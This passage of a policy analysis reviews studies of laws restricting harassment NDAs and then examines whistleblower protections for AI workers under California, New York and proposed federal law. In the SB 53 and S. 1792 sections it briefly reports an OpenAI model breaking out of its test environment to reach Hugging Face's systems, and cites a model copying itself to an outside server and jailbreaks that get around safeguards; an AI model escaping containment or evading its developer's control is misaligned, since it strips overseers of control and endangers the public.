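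The changes in working conditions matter more. Recorded injuries fell by about 6%, and official findings of safety and employment violations also fell. Annual staff turnover dropped by about one percentage point, from a little over 20%. Some of the drop in injuries may reflect less work, because total hours fell by about 4%, so injuries per hour worked fell by only about 2.5%. The OSHA study makes the fall in violations more persuasive, because if workers were prompting more inspections, the fall is less likely to be the result of inspectors paying less attention.

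Ljungqvist, who discussed the draft at a conference, called it "a compelling and important paper" but had several objections. States that restricted NDAs may have passed other worker protections around the same time. National companies may have changed their contracts in every state, and workers can read Glassdoor reviews from any state. The team also did not measure whether workers' disclosures increased first at the companies that later improved, which would be the best test of its theory.

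Another objection concerned the team's use of logarithms. Because zero has no logarithm, the team added one to every count of injuries and violations before taking the logarithm. Adding 0.5 or 2 instead could change the results, especially for violations, since most companies had none in a given state and year. Ljungqvist recommended a method designed for counts. Until the team tries it, the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

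### Fewer women hired at startups

The least welcome result comes from Chen and colleagues, who used LinkedIn profiles to study hiring at 52,607 venture-backed startups in the years just after their founding. After a state restricted silencing clauses, startups based there hired 7.8% fewer women a year than they otherwise would have. The average startup hired only 1.1 women a year in its home state, so this is about one fewer woman a year for every 11 or 12 startups.

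There was no clear change in the hiring of men. Relative to men's hiring, women's hiring fell by 5 to 6%, which may be the better figure because it removes the effect of anything that changed all hiring in those states. Among startups that had never hired a woman, the chance of hiring one within four years fell by 4.9 percentage points, from a typical level of about 40%.

Chen and colleagues think employers caused most of this. Harassment costs a company more if women can speak publicly about it. A larger company can train its managers and investigate complaints. A startup with five employees and no human resources department may decide it is cheaper not to hire the people most likely to have something to report. That would be sex discrimination, but a rejected applicant could rarely prove it.

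Several details fit this explanation. Startups hired about 10% fewer junior women, who face more harassment, but the change for senior women was not statistically significant. The fall was about 11% at startups with ten or fewer employees, and close to zero at those where women already made up a large share of the staff. Startups did not hire fewer women outside their home states, where the new law did not apply. As a precedent, Chen and colleagues cite research that found the Americans with Disabilities Act reduced the employment of disabled workers, apparently because employers worried about the cost of complying.

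The size of the effect is uncertain because the 8% estimate changes with the data included. The fall was 3.4% in data from before 2020, when the pandemic disrupted hiring, and 12% when California and New York, which have many of the startups, were left out. The pre-2020 data cover very little time after the laws passed, so the 3.4% figure may not show the full effect.

Women may also have become less willing to join startups. If so, startups should have had to offer them higher pay relative to men, and Chen and colleagues found no sign of this. But they used salaries estimated from people's jobs and profiles, not actual pay, so they could easily have missed it.

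The study's main evidence against this objection comes from the federal Speak Out Act, which Congress imposed on states that had not chosen to pass a law. Startups in those states hired 14 to 15% fewer women after the Act, compared with startups in states that already had laws. This weakens the argument that women in the reforming states were simply more alert to harassment already.

But the federal Act's larger estimated effect is odd, because the Act is much weaker than the strongest state laws. The data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 1% to 25%, so the federal effect may not be larger. The comparison is also with states that already had their own laws, so any other difference between the two groups of states in 2023 and 2024, such as a slump in venture investment that hit one group harder, would distort the result.

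Some women who already worked at startups seem to have benefited. Their share of promotions to manager or director rose by about three percentage points after the state laws passed, although the evidence for this is weaker. Men made up a larger share of the managers who left, and more of these men took worse-paid jobs or spent a long time out of work. Companies may have been pushing out managers who were a legal risk, and some of the men may have left because they feared accusations.

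The startups also raised less money. Their chance of receiving venture funding in a given year fell by 2.8 percentage points, from an average of 31%, and they completed about 12% fewer funding rounds. Chen and colleagues suggest that investors were avoiding legal risk or pressing companies to change. But 12% is a large drop for a rule about silencing clauses to cause, so something else may have been happening to startups in these states. A shortage of money alone would not explain why they hired fewer women but not clearly fewer men.

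### Can both hiring studies be right?

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because deHaan and colleagues measured how quickly companies filled jobs but not whether they hired men or women. A company could fill its vacancies faster while hiring fewer women.

The two studies also covered very different employers. The main sample in the job-postings study covers listed companies, which usually have human resources departments and reputations to protect. The typical startup in the other study had only four employees. deHaan and colleagues found a similar effect on vacancies at private companies, but those companies post jobs on their own websites, and few new startups recruit that way.

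Chen and colleagues also found no significant change in the number of women hired by listed technology companies. But their estimate is consistent with anything from an 11% fall to a 17% rise, so it doesn't settle whether hiring changed.

One result may even have helped cause the other. If large employers became better places to work, fewer women would have had a reason to leave them for a startup. The lower turnover that deHaan and colleagues found fits this idea, though neither team tested it. Chen and colleagues would reply that the fall was greatest at the smallest and most male startups, and that applicants seldom know much about a company's inner workings before they join. But applicants can often tell how small a company is and whether its employees are all men.

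A legislator could reasonably accept both findings. The laws probably made established workplaces somewhat better but may have made very small companies more reluctant to hire women. The first effect reaches far more workers, but the second harms the people the laws were meant to protect. Both papers are recent drafts that other researchers have had little time to check.

### The NDA rule was not the only change

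None of these studies shows what would happen if a state changed only its rule on silencing clauses. In their working paper, Sockin and colleagues note that the laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois also strengthened protection from retaliation for workers who speak out. A worker who posted a harsh review in 2020 may have worried less about a lawsuit over an NDA, or less about being fired, and the data can't separate these reasons. The Upjohn Institute says reviewers hid less about themselves presumably because they were less afraid of retaliation, which points to the laws' retaliation protections.

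Many versions of the laws also set out model harassment policies and training programmes, according to *Workplace Harassment Risk, Non-disclosure Agreements, and Information Flow* (Friebel, Jia and colleagues, 2023). Training could improve a workplace even if nobody spoke to a journalist. Several states tried to restrict forced arbitration at the same time, and news coverage of the laws may have encouraged some people to speak regardless of the laws' terms.

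The federal Speak Out Act is closer to a test of the NDA rule alone, because it has no retaliation protection or training requirement. Researchers could check whether Glassdoor reviews became more critical after December 2022 in states without their own law. Of the four teams, only Chen and colleagues studied the Act, and they measured hiring rather than speech.

We also learn little about settlements from the studies, because several states restricted hiring contracts and settlements together. Interviews about California's 2018 settlement law provide some evidence. According to a policy brief from Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026), most people researchers asked about settlement amounts said the amounts had not fallen. Survivors who could talk about what had happened described feeling liberated, while those who could not described isolation, fear of enforcement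 and difficulty finding work.

### What the results predict for AI workers

A carve-out for AI risk speech would probably increase public criticism of AI companies. Glassdoor reviews changed most in industries where NDAs are common, and most computing workers have signed one. The increase in non-financial news came entirely from companies that already received a lot of press coverage, as the leading AI companies do.

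But the increase in news also came mainly from companies with large workforces. Holstead and colleagues suggest this is because large companies find it harder to work out who spoke to a journalist. OpenAI has a large staff, but perhaps only a dozen people have seen the results of a particular safety test, so the company would have few people to suspect if those results appeared in a newspaper. The effects of the harassment laws may therefore overstate how much a similar law for AI would encourage people with rare technical knowledge to speak.

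The results are even less informative about disclosing technical evidence. All the laws let employers go on protecting trade secrets, and news about company finances, which the laws did not cover, stayed about the same. Workers seem to have said more about the subjects the laws covered and not much more about anything else. If a carve-out for AI workers also lets employers protect trade secrets, workers will probably share more opinions and more accounts of broken promises, but few test results.

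The hiring benefits are a poor argument for such a law. deHaan and colleagues found no significant effect on vacancies for highly skilled jobs, remote jobs or jobs that require a lot of experience. For highly skilled jobs, they estimated a 1.4% fall in the time to close a vacancy, so a small benefit is possible. They attribute this to experienced people having other ways to learn about an employer. An AI researcher choosing between two companies can probably ask a friend at each. The people who most need to hear about a dangerous model don't have those contacts, and none of the four teams measured whether the public became safer.

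Also, no one measured how workers respond when they have a fortune to lose. The worst likely outcome for most people who review their employer online is losing a job or paying a lawyer. Daniel Kokotajlo risked vested equity that made up most of his family's wealth. A law that protected such equity might affect AI workers much more than the harassment laws affected ordinary employees. It might also affect them less, if they still fear losing future pay that no contract has promised them.

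AI companies might also respond as the startups apparently did, by avoiding the people most likely to speak, perhaps safety researchers or applicants who have signed an open letter. This seems most plausible at very small companies, where the fall in women's hiring was clearest. A large AI company would find it harder to do without safety researchers, but it could still prefer those who have never publicly criticised an employer.

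If California passed a carve-out for AI risk speech, its effects would be difficult to measure. Most of the leading American AI companies are in California, so researchers would have very few similar companies elsewhere to compare them with.

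## What AI workers may say under present law

AI workers who warn about danger already have some legal protection, mostly from whistleblower laws and little from laws on silencing clauses. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to retaliate against workers who report certain matters to certain recipients. They usually protect a worker who tells a government agency or a manager, but not one who tells a journalist or a job applicant. The strongest harassment laws, by contrast, let workers tell anyone.

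### General whistleblower laws

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the most important of these laws for staff at the leading AI companies is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, because most of those companies have their headquarters there. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe their employer broke a federal, state or local law and who report it to a government agency, or to someone in the company who has authority over them or can investigate. Employers may not adopt policies that prevent these reports. Workers who win a retaliation case can recover lost pay, other damages and legal fees, and the employer may have to pay a penalty of up to $10,000.

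Section 1102.5 does not protect reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. The Institute imagines a company whose tests show that a model can, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. An employee who tells the government has no protection under section 1102.5 unless the release violated some law or regulation.

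New York's general law is better on this point. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law also protects workers who reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if those activities are legal. It covers former employees and many independent contractors. But workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. The exceptions include imminent and serious danger to the public.

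States protect mostly reports of illegal conduct, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who describe New York as the only exception. The Institute for Law & AI points out that Illinois also goes further, protecting any employee who discloses information in the good-faith belief that it relates to a substantial and specific danger. An engineer in an AI company's New York or Chicago office could therefore report the biological weapons risk to the authorities with some confidence, but a colleague in San Francisco with the same evidence could not rely on California's general law.

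Workers not protected by a statute can sometimes sue under judge-made law, which in many states forbids employers to fire people for reasons that violate a clear public policy. Courts may accept that firing someone for reporting a serious danger violates such a policy. But the Institute notes that even a lawyer often can't predict the result, so this is little help to someone deciding whether to speak.

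### Federal laws written for other purposes

No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes how Congress has instead passed laws for particular industries, including nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. AI has no such law yet, so AI workers must fit their warnings under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

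Securities law offers the most promising protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud or violations of SEC rules. If such a company tells investors that its model passed every safety test, an employee who knows that it failed several may be able to report this as fraud. If the company tells investors the truth, the employee probably has nothing to report under the Act, even if the model is very dangerous.

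In 2024, whistleblowers at OpenAI wrote to the SEC alleging that the company's agreements illegally restricted reports about securities violations. According to Luskin, the agreements allegedly required staff to give up whistleblower rewards and to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley obtained the letter and introduced a bill for AI workers in 2025.

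Federal labour law is unusual because it can protect speech to the public. It covers employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether they complain to a manager or to a newspaper. Researchers who protest together against silencing clauses or retaliation have a good claim to this protection. If they jointly warn that a model could help terrorists, their claim is weaker, because the danger is to the public and has less to do with their jobs. The 2024 open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff combined both kinds of complaint, so it is hard to say how a dispute over it would have ended. Labour law excludes supervisors and independent contractors, and usually does not protect someone who speaks only for themselves.

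### Who California's SB 53 protects

In September 2025 California partly filled the gap for dangers that break no law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, regulates "frontier developers", the companies that use the most computing power to train AI models. Some of its rules apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

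SB 53 protects only "covered employees". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that these are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, but an engineer who builds training software and happens to see an alarming test result may not count as "responsible" for that risk. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the labour law blog OnLabor, thinks it unclear whom the definition covers, and quotes a critic who observed that it leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors.

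An earlier version of the bill covered contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Another change helped workers. The earlier version defined a critical risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the final law lowered that number to 50.

### The catastrophic threshold

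A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's safety rules, or activities that create a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, as long as the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk". The danger standard is almost the same as New York's, except that the "catastrophic risk" condition makes it much narrower.

A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and the company's model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

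The worker needs only reasonable cause to believe that such a risk exists, and the law does not set a minimum probability. But many serious dangers fall outside the definition. Gantt gives the example of models that encourage emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes. A chatbot could harm hundreds of people this way without any single incident harming more than 50. The Institute for Law & AI, writing about the earlier version, imagined a model that helps terrorists build and use conventional explosives. The final law probably excludes this too, however many people die, because conventional explosives are not on its list of weapons and the terrorists would be directing the attack.

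Sayidali and colleagues describe an incident in which an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the state's attorney general, the warning would have concerned one of the listed behaviours, evading the developer's control. But to be protected, the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the escape could injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Few people can estimate the damage from an event that hasn't happened yet, and an employee whose estimate fell below both thresholds would not be protected.

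### Reports, contracts and remedies under SB 53

SB 53 protects reports to the California attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A frontier developer may not retaliate against someone for making such a report, or make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that prevents one. Because the law expressly covers contracts, a company would break it just by asking a safety researcher to sign an NDA that forbids these reports. In this respect, SB 53 is closer to the SEC's rule than to the Speak Out Act, which only stops courts from enforcing a clause.

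Companies must also tell employees about these rights by posting notices at work, informing new hires and remote staff, and giving written notice every year that employees acknowledge, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). This addresses a weakness of most harassment laws, which rely on workers finding out that an old clause no longer binds them. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) praised the law for recognising that employees need reminders of their rights, though she criticised the rest of it.

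Large frontier developers must set up an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary. The law's official digest, published by the nonprofit news organisation CalMatters, describes the test for using this channel as a good-faith belief, which is probably easier to meet than the "reasonable cause" needed for an outside report. The channel could be valuable at a company whose directors would act on bad news if they heard it, but is less useful if they have already approved the risk.

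SB 53's remedies are weak. A worker who wins can recover legal fees. But *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, a 2026 Bloomberg Government article by two whistleblower lawyers, notes that SB 53, unlike other California whistleblower laws, does not explicitly authorise compensation for lost income or emotional distress. A court might still award it under general principles, but a researcher deciding whether to risk a very well-paid job would want explicit authorisation.

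### How SB 53 widens the older law

SB 53 may help more workers through its safety rules than through its whistleblower section. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must publish a framework for managing risk, issue a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

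A company that breaks SB 53's rules violates state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of any law. An engineer who builds training software may not be a covered employee under SB 53. But if the engineer learns that the company skipped a test its published framework requires, section 1102.5 protects a report to the state and provides its full remedies. The criticism that SB 53 leaves out most of the workforce is therefore right about dangers that break no law, but mostly wrong about broken safety promises.

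This also changes the answer for Bullock and Arnold's imaginary company, which releases a model that can plan cyberattacks and misrepresents its test results. They devised the example before SB 53 passed, when it was doubtful that the company had broken any law. Its false statements might now be illegal. The attacks in the example would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the law's $1 billion threshold, so an employee would have to show either that the attacks could also seriously injure more than 50 people, which is plausible if they disable a hospital or a power grid, or that the company had lied about following its own framework.

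An honest company could publish a weak framework, follow it exactly, and describe the results accurately. Its staff would have no violation to report, so only the covered employees could safely go to the state, and only about a catastrophic risk.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, was signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025. It sets safety and reporting duties for large developers but appears to have no whistleblower section like California's. New York workers depend instead on section 740. The omission matters less because section 740 already covers dangers that break no law, has no 50-person threshold and applies regardless of the worker's job title.

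### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would protect AI workers throughout the country. It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when he introduced it, and another Democrat has since joined them. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer, not just frontier developers.

These workers could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced AI system or, most broadly, a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. They need only a reasonable belief that one of these has occurred.

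The last category would cover Gantt's psychotic episodes, the conventional explosives and probably the escape to Hugging Face, and no one would have to estimate the number of victims. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold expect that the phrase will probably exclude highly speculative fears about the future. A researcher who reports that a model copied itself to an outside server during a test is describing something specific, but one who reports that the company's whole approach will eventually produce an uncontrollable system may not be, even though some researchers think that is the greater danger.

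Another limit is that the bill directly protects only reports that someone failed to respond appropriately to a danger, not reports that the danger exists. A company could argue that it had responded by adding a safeguard, even if the worker considers that safeguard useless. The worker would then have to show a reasonable belief that the safeguard was inadequate. A specialist could often do this, but a junior contractor might not be able to.

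Luskin wants S. 1792 to cover breaches of a company's internal safety rules, and gives the example of OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. California law now covers such breaches when the rules are part of a large developer's published framework. S. 1792 would not cover them on that basis alone, because its list of violations includes only violations of federal law. A worker who reported the rushed tests would have to show that they were also an inadequate response to a specific danger.

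S. 1792 would protect reports to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone in the company who can deal with the problem. An employer could not fire, demote, threaten, harass or blacklist a worker for making one. The worker would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not decide within 180 days, the worker could take the case to a jury in federal court.

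A worker who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal fees. Someone who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million in back pay, assuming no other earnings. Many AI workers could lose more in company shares than in pay, but Sayidali and colleagues doubt whether courts would treat the loss of shares as retaliation, especially at a private company whose shares are hard to value.

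| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | Protected recipients | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected violations of any law | Government agencies; managers and others who can investigate | Lost pay and other damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees; many contractors | Suspected violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Public bodies; supervisors | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000; punitive damages in the worst cases |
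| California, SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for critical safety risks | Dangers from catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | State attorney general; federal authorities; managers and covered colleagues who can investigate | Legal fees; no express right to damages |
| S. 1792 (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors of any employer | AI-related violations of federal law; security lapses; failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Agencies; Congress; managers and others who can act | Reinstatement, double back pay, other damages, legal fees |

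### Silencing clauses and arbitration under S. 1792

Under S. 1792, no contract could waive or alter a worker's rights, including a contract that requires arbitration first. Bullock and Arnold think this clearly resolves the problem of NDAs. It would settle the easiest case, in which a company fires a researcher for reporting a danger to an agency. The company couldn't use an NDA as a defense or force the researcher's claim into arbitration.

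The outcome is less clear when the company starts the arbitration, as Meta did against Sarah Wynn-Williams. Suppose a former researcher tells a senator about a dangerous model, and the company brings an arbitration claim against her for breaking her severance agreement. The bill's arbitration wording concerns agreements that make workers arbitrate before they seek relief, and does not mention claims by employers. She could argue that the company's claim is retaliation, since the bill covers discrimination in "post-employment" terms, or that an order to keep quiet would alter her rights. She would have a good argument, but she might have to make it to the arbitrator first.

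Trade secrets create a similar difficulty. The bill protects a "lawful act" of providing information, but the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials covers only suspected violations of law. If a danger breaks no law, an employer could argue that a worker who gave officials the company's test results acted unlawfully, so the bill doesn't protect the disclosure. A court might well reject this argument, because it would defeat much of the purpose of covering lawful dangers. But the bill doesn't rule it out, and a worker who reports a lawful catastrophic risk under SB 53 could face the same argument.

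### What has happened in Congress

Grassley introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the committee responsible for labour, according to U.S. Senate records. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no later action. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a matching bill in the House.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the defence policy bill for fiscal 2027. Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, so an amendment can become law without a separate vote. But submitting an amendment does not add it to the bill. The Congressional Record shows senators' amendments to this bill "ordered to lie on the table", where they stay unless the Senate takes them up.

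The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by only 216 votes to 212, a week after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Congress had still not finished the bill on 17 November, when *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that senators expected to pass it before the end of the session. By then the Senate had a manager's amendment, a package of changes to the bill. The article mentions a child protection bill in the package, but not the AI whistleblower proposal. If the proposal is not in the final law, S. 1792 will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

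By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of other AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues consider a step forward only "to an extent". They credit all the federal proposals with using a reasonable-belief standard, protecting internal and external reports, and barring forced arbitration agreed before a dispute, but criticise them all for covering only people the company pays. An unpaid academic who finds a dangerous flaw could lose access to the model for reporting it and have no legal claim.

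In August, after the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still waiting for a committee vote. A containment rule would help whistleblowers even if it never mentioned them, because section 1102.5 already protects California employees who report violations of federal law.

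### Could Congress displace the state laws?

S. 1792 has no clause on state law, so California, New York and Illinois could keep their protections and workers could use whichever was strongest. The danger to state protections comes from proposals to stop states from regulating AI. The House passed a moratorium in May 2025, but the Senate removed it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order with a similar aim. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

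A future federal law could displace SB 53. Its effect on other state protections would depend on whether Congress blocked only laws written for AI or every state law that affects AI companies. If Congress blocked only AI laws, section 1102.5 and section 740 would probably survive because they apply to employers of all kinds, but SB 53 probably would not unless Congress made an exception for whistleblowers. Without SB 53, section 1102.5 would also protect less, because it would no longer cover reports that a company had violated SB 53's safety rules.

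Obernolte, who introduced the House version of the whistleblower bill, was also the main force behind the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, according to Bullock and Arnold. If Congress adopted both the bill and the moratorium, most AI workers might be better protected than they are now. If it adopted only the moratorium, safety researchers in California could lose their right to report catastrophic risks when no law has been broken.

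### Speech to the public

SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts protects only reports to the recipients it names, which do not include journalists or the public. The Bloomberg Government article overstates the law when it claims that SB 53 stops companies from using confidentiality agreements to bar employees from "speaking publicly". Bullock and Arnold expect S. 1792 not to protect disclosures to the media and watchdog groups either.

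Public disclosures about AI can create risks that describing harassment does not. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. These risks justify restricting technical details, but a worker can often warn the public without giving any, for example by saying that the company released a model after it failed the company's own safety test.

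Officials may also be unable to do much about a danger that breaks no law. If the California attorney general learns that a company is about to release a risky model, there may be no law to enforce. Legislators could write one, so it matters that S. 1792 protects reports to any member of Congress. But SB 53 does not name state legislators, who could change California's law.

California's rule on hiring and exit agreements may give workers some freedom to speak publicly, because it protects disclosures to anyone about unlawful acts in the workplace. If a company lies about catastrophic risk in breach of SB 53, an employee could argue that no clause in those agreements can stop them from telling a newspaper. But the rule limits contracts, and neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects a report to a newspaper from retaliation, so the employee might win a lawsuit over the NDA and still lose the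 job.

Former employees face more risk from their contracts than from dismissal. If Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI today, SB 53 and section 1102.5 would protect only his reports to officials or managers, and California's exit rule would help only if he could point to an unlawful act. None of these laws would clearly protect a former employee who told the public that a company was behaving legally but recklessly.

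## How a carve-out for AI safety speech could be drafted

Legislators could not protect that former employee just by replacing "harassment" with "AI danger" in a harassment law.

A researcher at a large AI company in San Francisco tests a new model three weeks before its release. She finds that it would help a person with a little biology training make a dangerous virus, which is well beyond the limit the company set for itself. Executives keep the release date and add a filter that blocks the most obvious requests. The researcher has seen people get around similar filters in an afternoon. When she was hired, she signed a broad NDA and a nondisparagement clause.

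The company has broken no law. SB 53 (reproduced in full in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks but does not set a minimum test result. This company's framework lets executives approve a model that failed a test if they consider the safeguards adequate. The company must publish a summary of its results, but not until the day of release, and it may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety. It can therefore comply with the law and still tell the public nothing during the three weeks when a warning might change the decision.

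### How far the comparison with harassment goes

The best argument for the harassment laws is that a private agreement can hide a danger to someone else. That argument applies at least as well to AI safety speech. The next assistant at Miramax could in principle have asked around or worked somewhere else, but people who might catch an engineered virus have no dealings with the AI company and so can't avoid the danger in those ways.

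AI warnings are in some ways easier to legislate for than harassment claims. Some harassment victims want privacy, so New York and Illinois allow secrecy in a settlement if the worker prefers it. A researcher who warns about AI risk has nothing private to protect, and she would put other people at risk if she took money to stay silent. An AI law therefore needs no such exception. Her claim is also easier to check, because a failed test leaves records that an official can ask to see.

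Harassment was already unlawful when legislators restricted silencing agreements, so they could rely on existing definitions of it. An AI law that protects speech about lawful conduct has to include its own definition of danger, and employers could still use NDAs to hide whatever that definition leaves out.

The researcher is also forecasting, while a harassment victim describes something that has already happened. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance that the model will contribute to a serious attack within a year. That is alarming for a harm of this size, but even if her estimate is right, there is a 98% chance that no such attack will happen and the company could say she was wrong. If ten researchers each warned about an independent 2% risk, there would be an 82% chance that none of the attacks happened. A law that protected only warnings that came true would protect very few of the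 people who honestly warned about risks like these.

Finally, unlike an account of harassment, the researcher's evidence could, if published, teach readers how to cause the harm she wants to prevent. It includes the exact questions that got the model to help with a virus.

### What existing wording would do for the researcher

The table applies four existing models to her case. The Speak Out-style rule is a hypothetical federal law that copies the Speak Out Act but covers AI risks instead of sexual harassment. "Contract only" means courts would not enforce her silencing clauses, but the company could still fire her.

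| Wording | Manager | State attorney general | Congress | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak Out-style rule for AI | No | No | No | No |
| The same rule without the need to allege a violation of law | Contract only | Contract only | Contract only | Contract only |
| California's SB 331 | No | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if she reasonably believes the risk is catastrophic | Yes, on the same condition | Unclear | No |
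| S. 1792 (proposed) | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond appropriately | Probably, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | No |

The Speak Out-style rule fails because the U.S. Congress limited the original to conduct alleged "to have violated Federal, Tribal, or State law". SB 331, the California Legislature's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021), fails similarly because it requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the conduct is unlawful. If the company had lied about the failed test in its published summary, both rows would probably change to "contract only", even for a journalist. The researcher's freedom to warn people would therefore depend on whether the company had lied as well as acted recklessly.

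SB 53 fits the employee's case unusually well because her job is to assess this kind of risk and the law's list of risks includes biological weapons. The company could still argue that the model only repeats what is in textbooks, since the law excludes information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". It is unclear whether SB 53 would protect a report to Congress, because it covers reports to "a federal authority" without defining the term.

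The U.S. Senate bill, S. 1792, would protect reports to any "regulatory or law enforcement agency", which probably includes a state attorney general. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposed amendments from AIWI and a risk research centre, would name state attorneys general explicitly. It would also protect reports that a company had broken a state AI law, which the bill currently leaves out.

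### What the worker may warn about

A rule limited to illegal conduct is the easiest to apply, because both the company and the researcher can ask a lawyer what the law forbids, but it would not help her. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) proposes also protecting reports to the government about significant risks to public welfare and about broken public commitments. The protection for reports about broken commitments would cover the researcher if her company had promised never to release a model that failed a biological test. But a company can avoid such reports by making no promises, so a law that relied on commitments alone would be hardest on the companies that had promised most.

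A "substantial and specific danger" standard fits her case much better, because she can name the model, the test it failed and the release date. The Institute for Law & AI points out that federal laws on railways and road transport already protect workers who report hazardous conditions. An employer can fairly object that "substantial" is vague. One employee might apply it to a virus and another to a chatbot's political opinions, and the company could not be sure in advance which employee it could discipline.

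S. 1792 uses this standard but also requires a "failure to appropriately respond", which the researcher's company could dispute by pointing to its filter. Gitau and colleagues want to delete those words, which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. The words stop a worker from accusing a company of ignoring a problem it is already fixing, but an official who receives such a report can ask the company what it has done.

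The third option is to protect only warnings about catastrophe, as SB 53 does for dangers that break no law. This keeps trivial complaints away from officials and may make a bill easier to pass. A California Assembly analysis listed Anthropic among SB 53's supporters, but two industry groups opposed the bill and three others would oppose it unless legislators amended it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would regulate the largest AI developers, uses the same threshold as SB 53, which is more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

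The FRONTIER Act uses the threshold to decide which risks developers must assess and manage. Those duties are expensive, so it makes sense to reserve them for the worst risks. Letting a worker report a danger costs much less. If the researcher thought the model could help someone infect 30 people, it would be odd to forbid her to tell the attorney general just because the threshold is 51 victims.

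State legislators have another reason to write the rule broadly. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in certain areas, including the disclosure of risk test results, but it would not affect general laws that do not target AI developers. A rule about workers' speech probably would not count as such an obligation, but developers might argue that it did. A law that protected warnings about serious danger from any employer's products would avoid that dispute and would also help workers in other industries, such as an engineer at a carmaker.

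### How sure the worker must be

For a warning to be protected, a legislature could require that it be correct, that the worker reasonably believe it, or only that she honestly believe it. Requiring a forecast to be correct makes little sense, since no one can prove in advance that an attack will happen.

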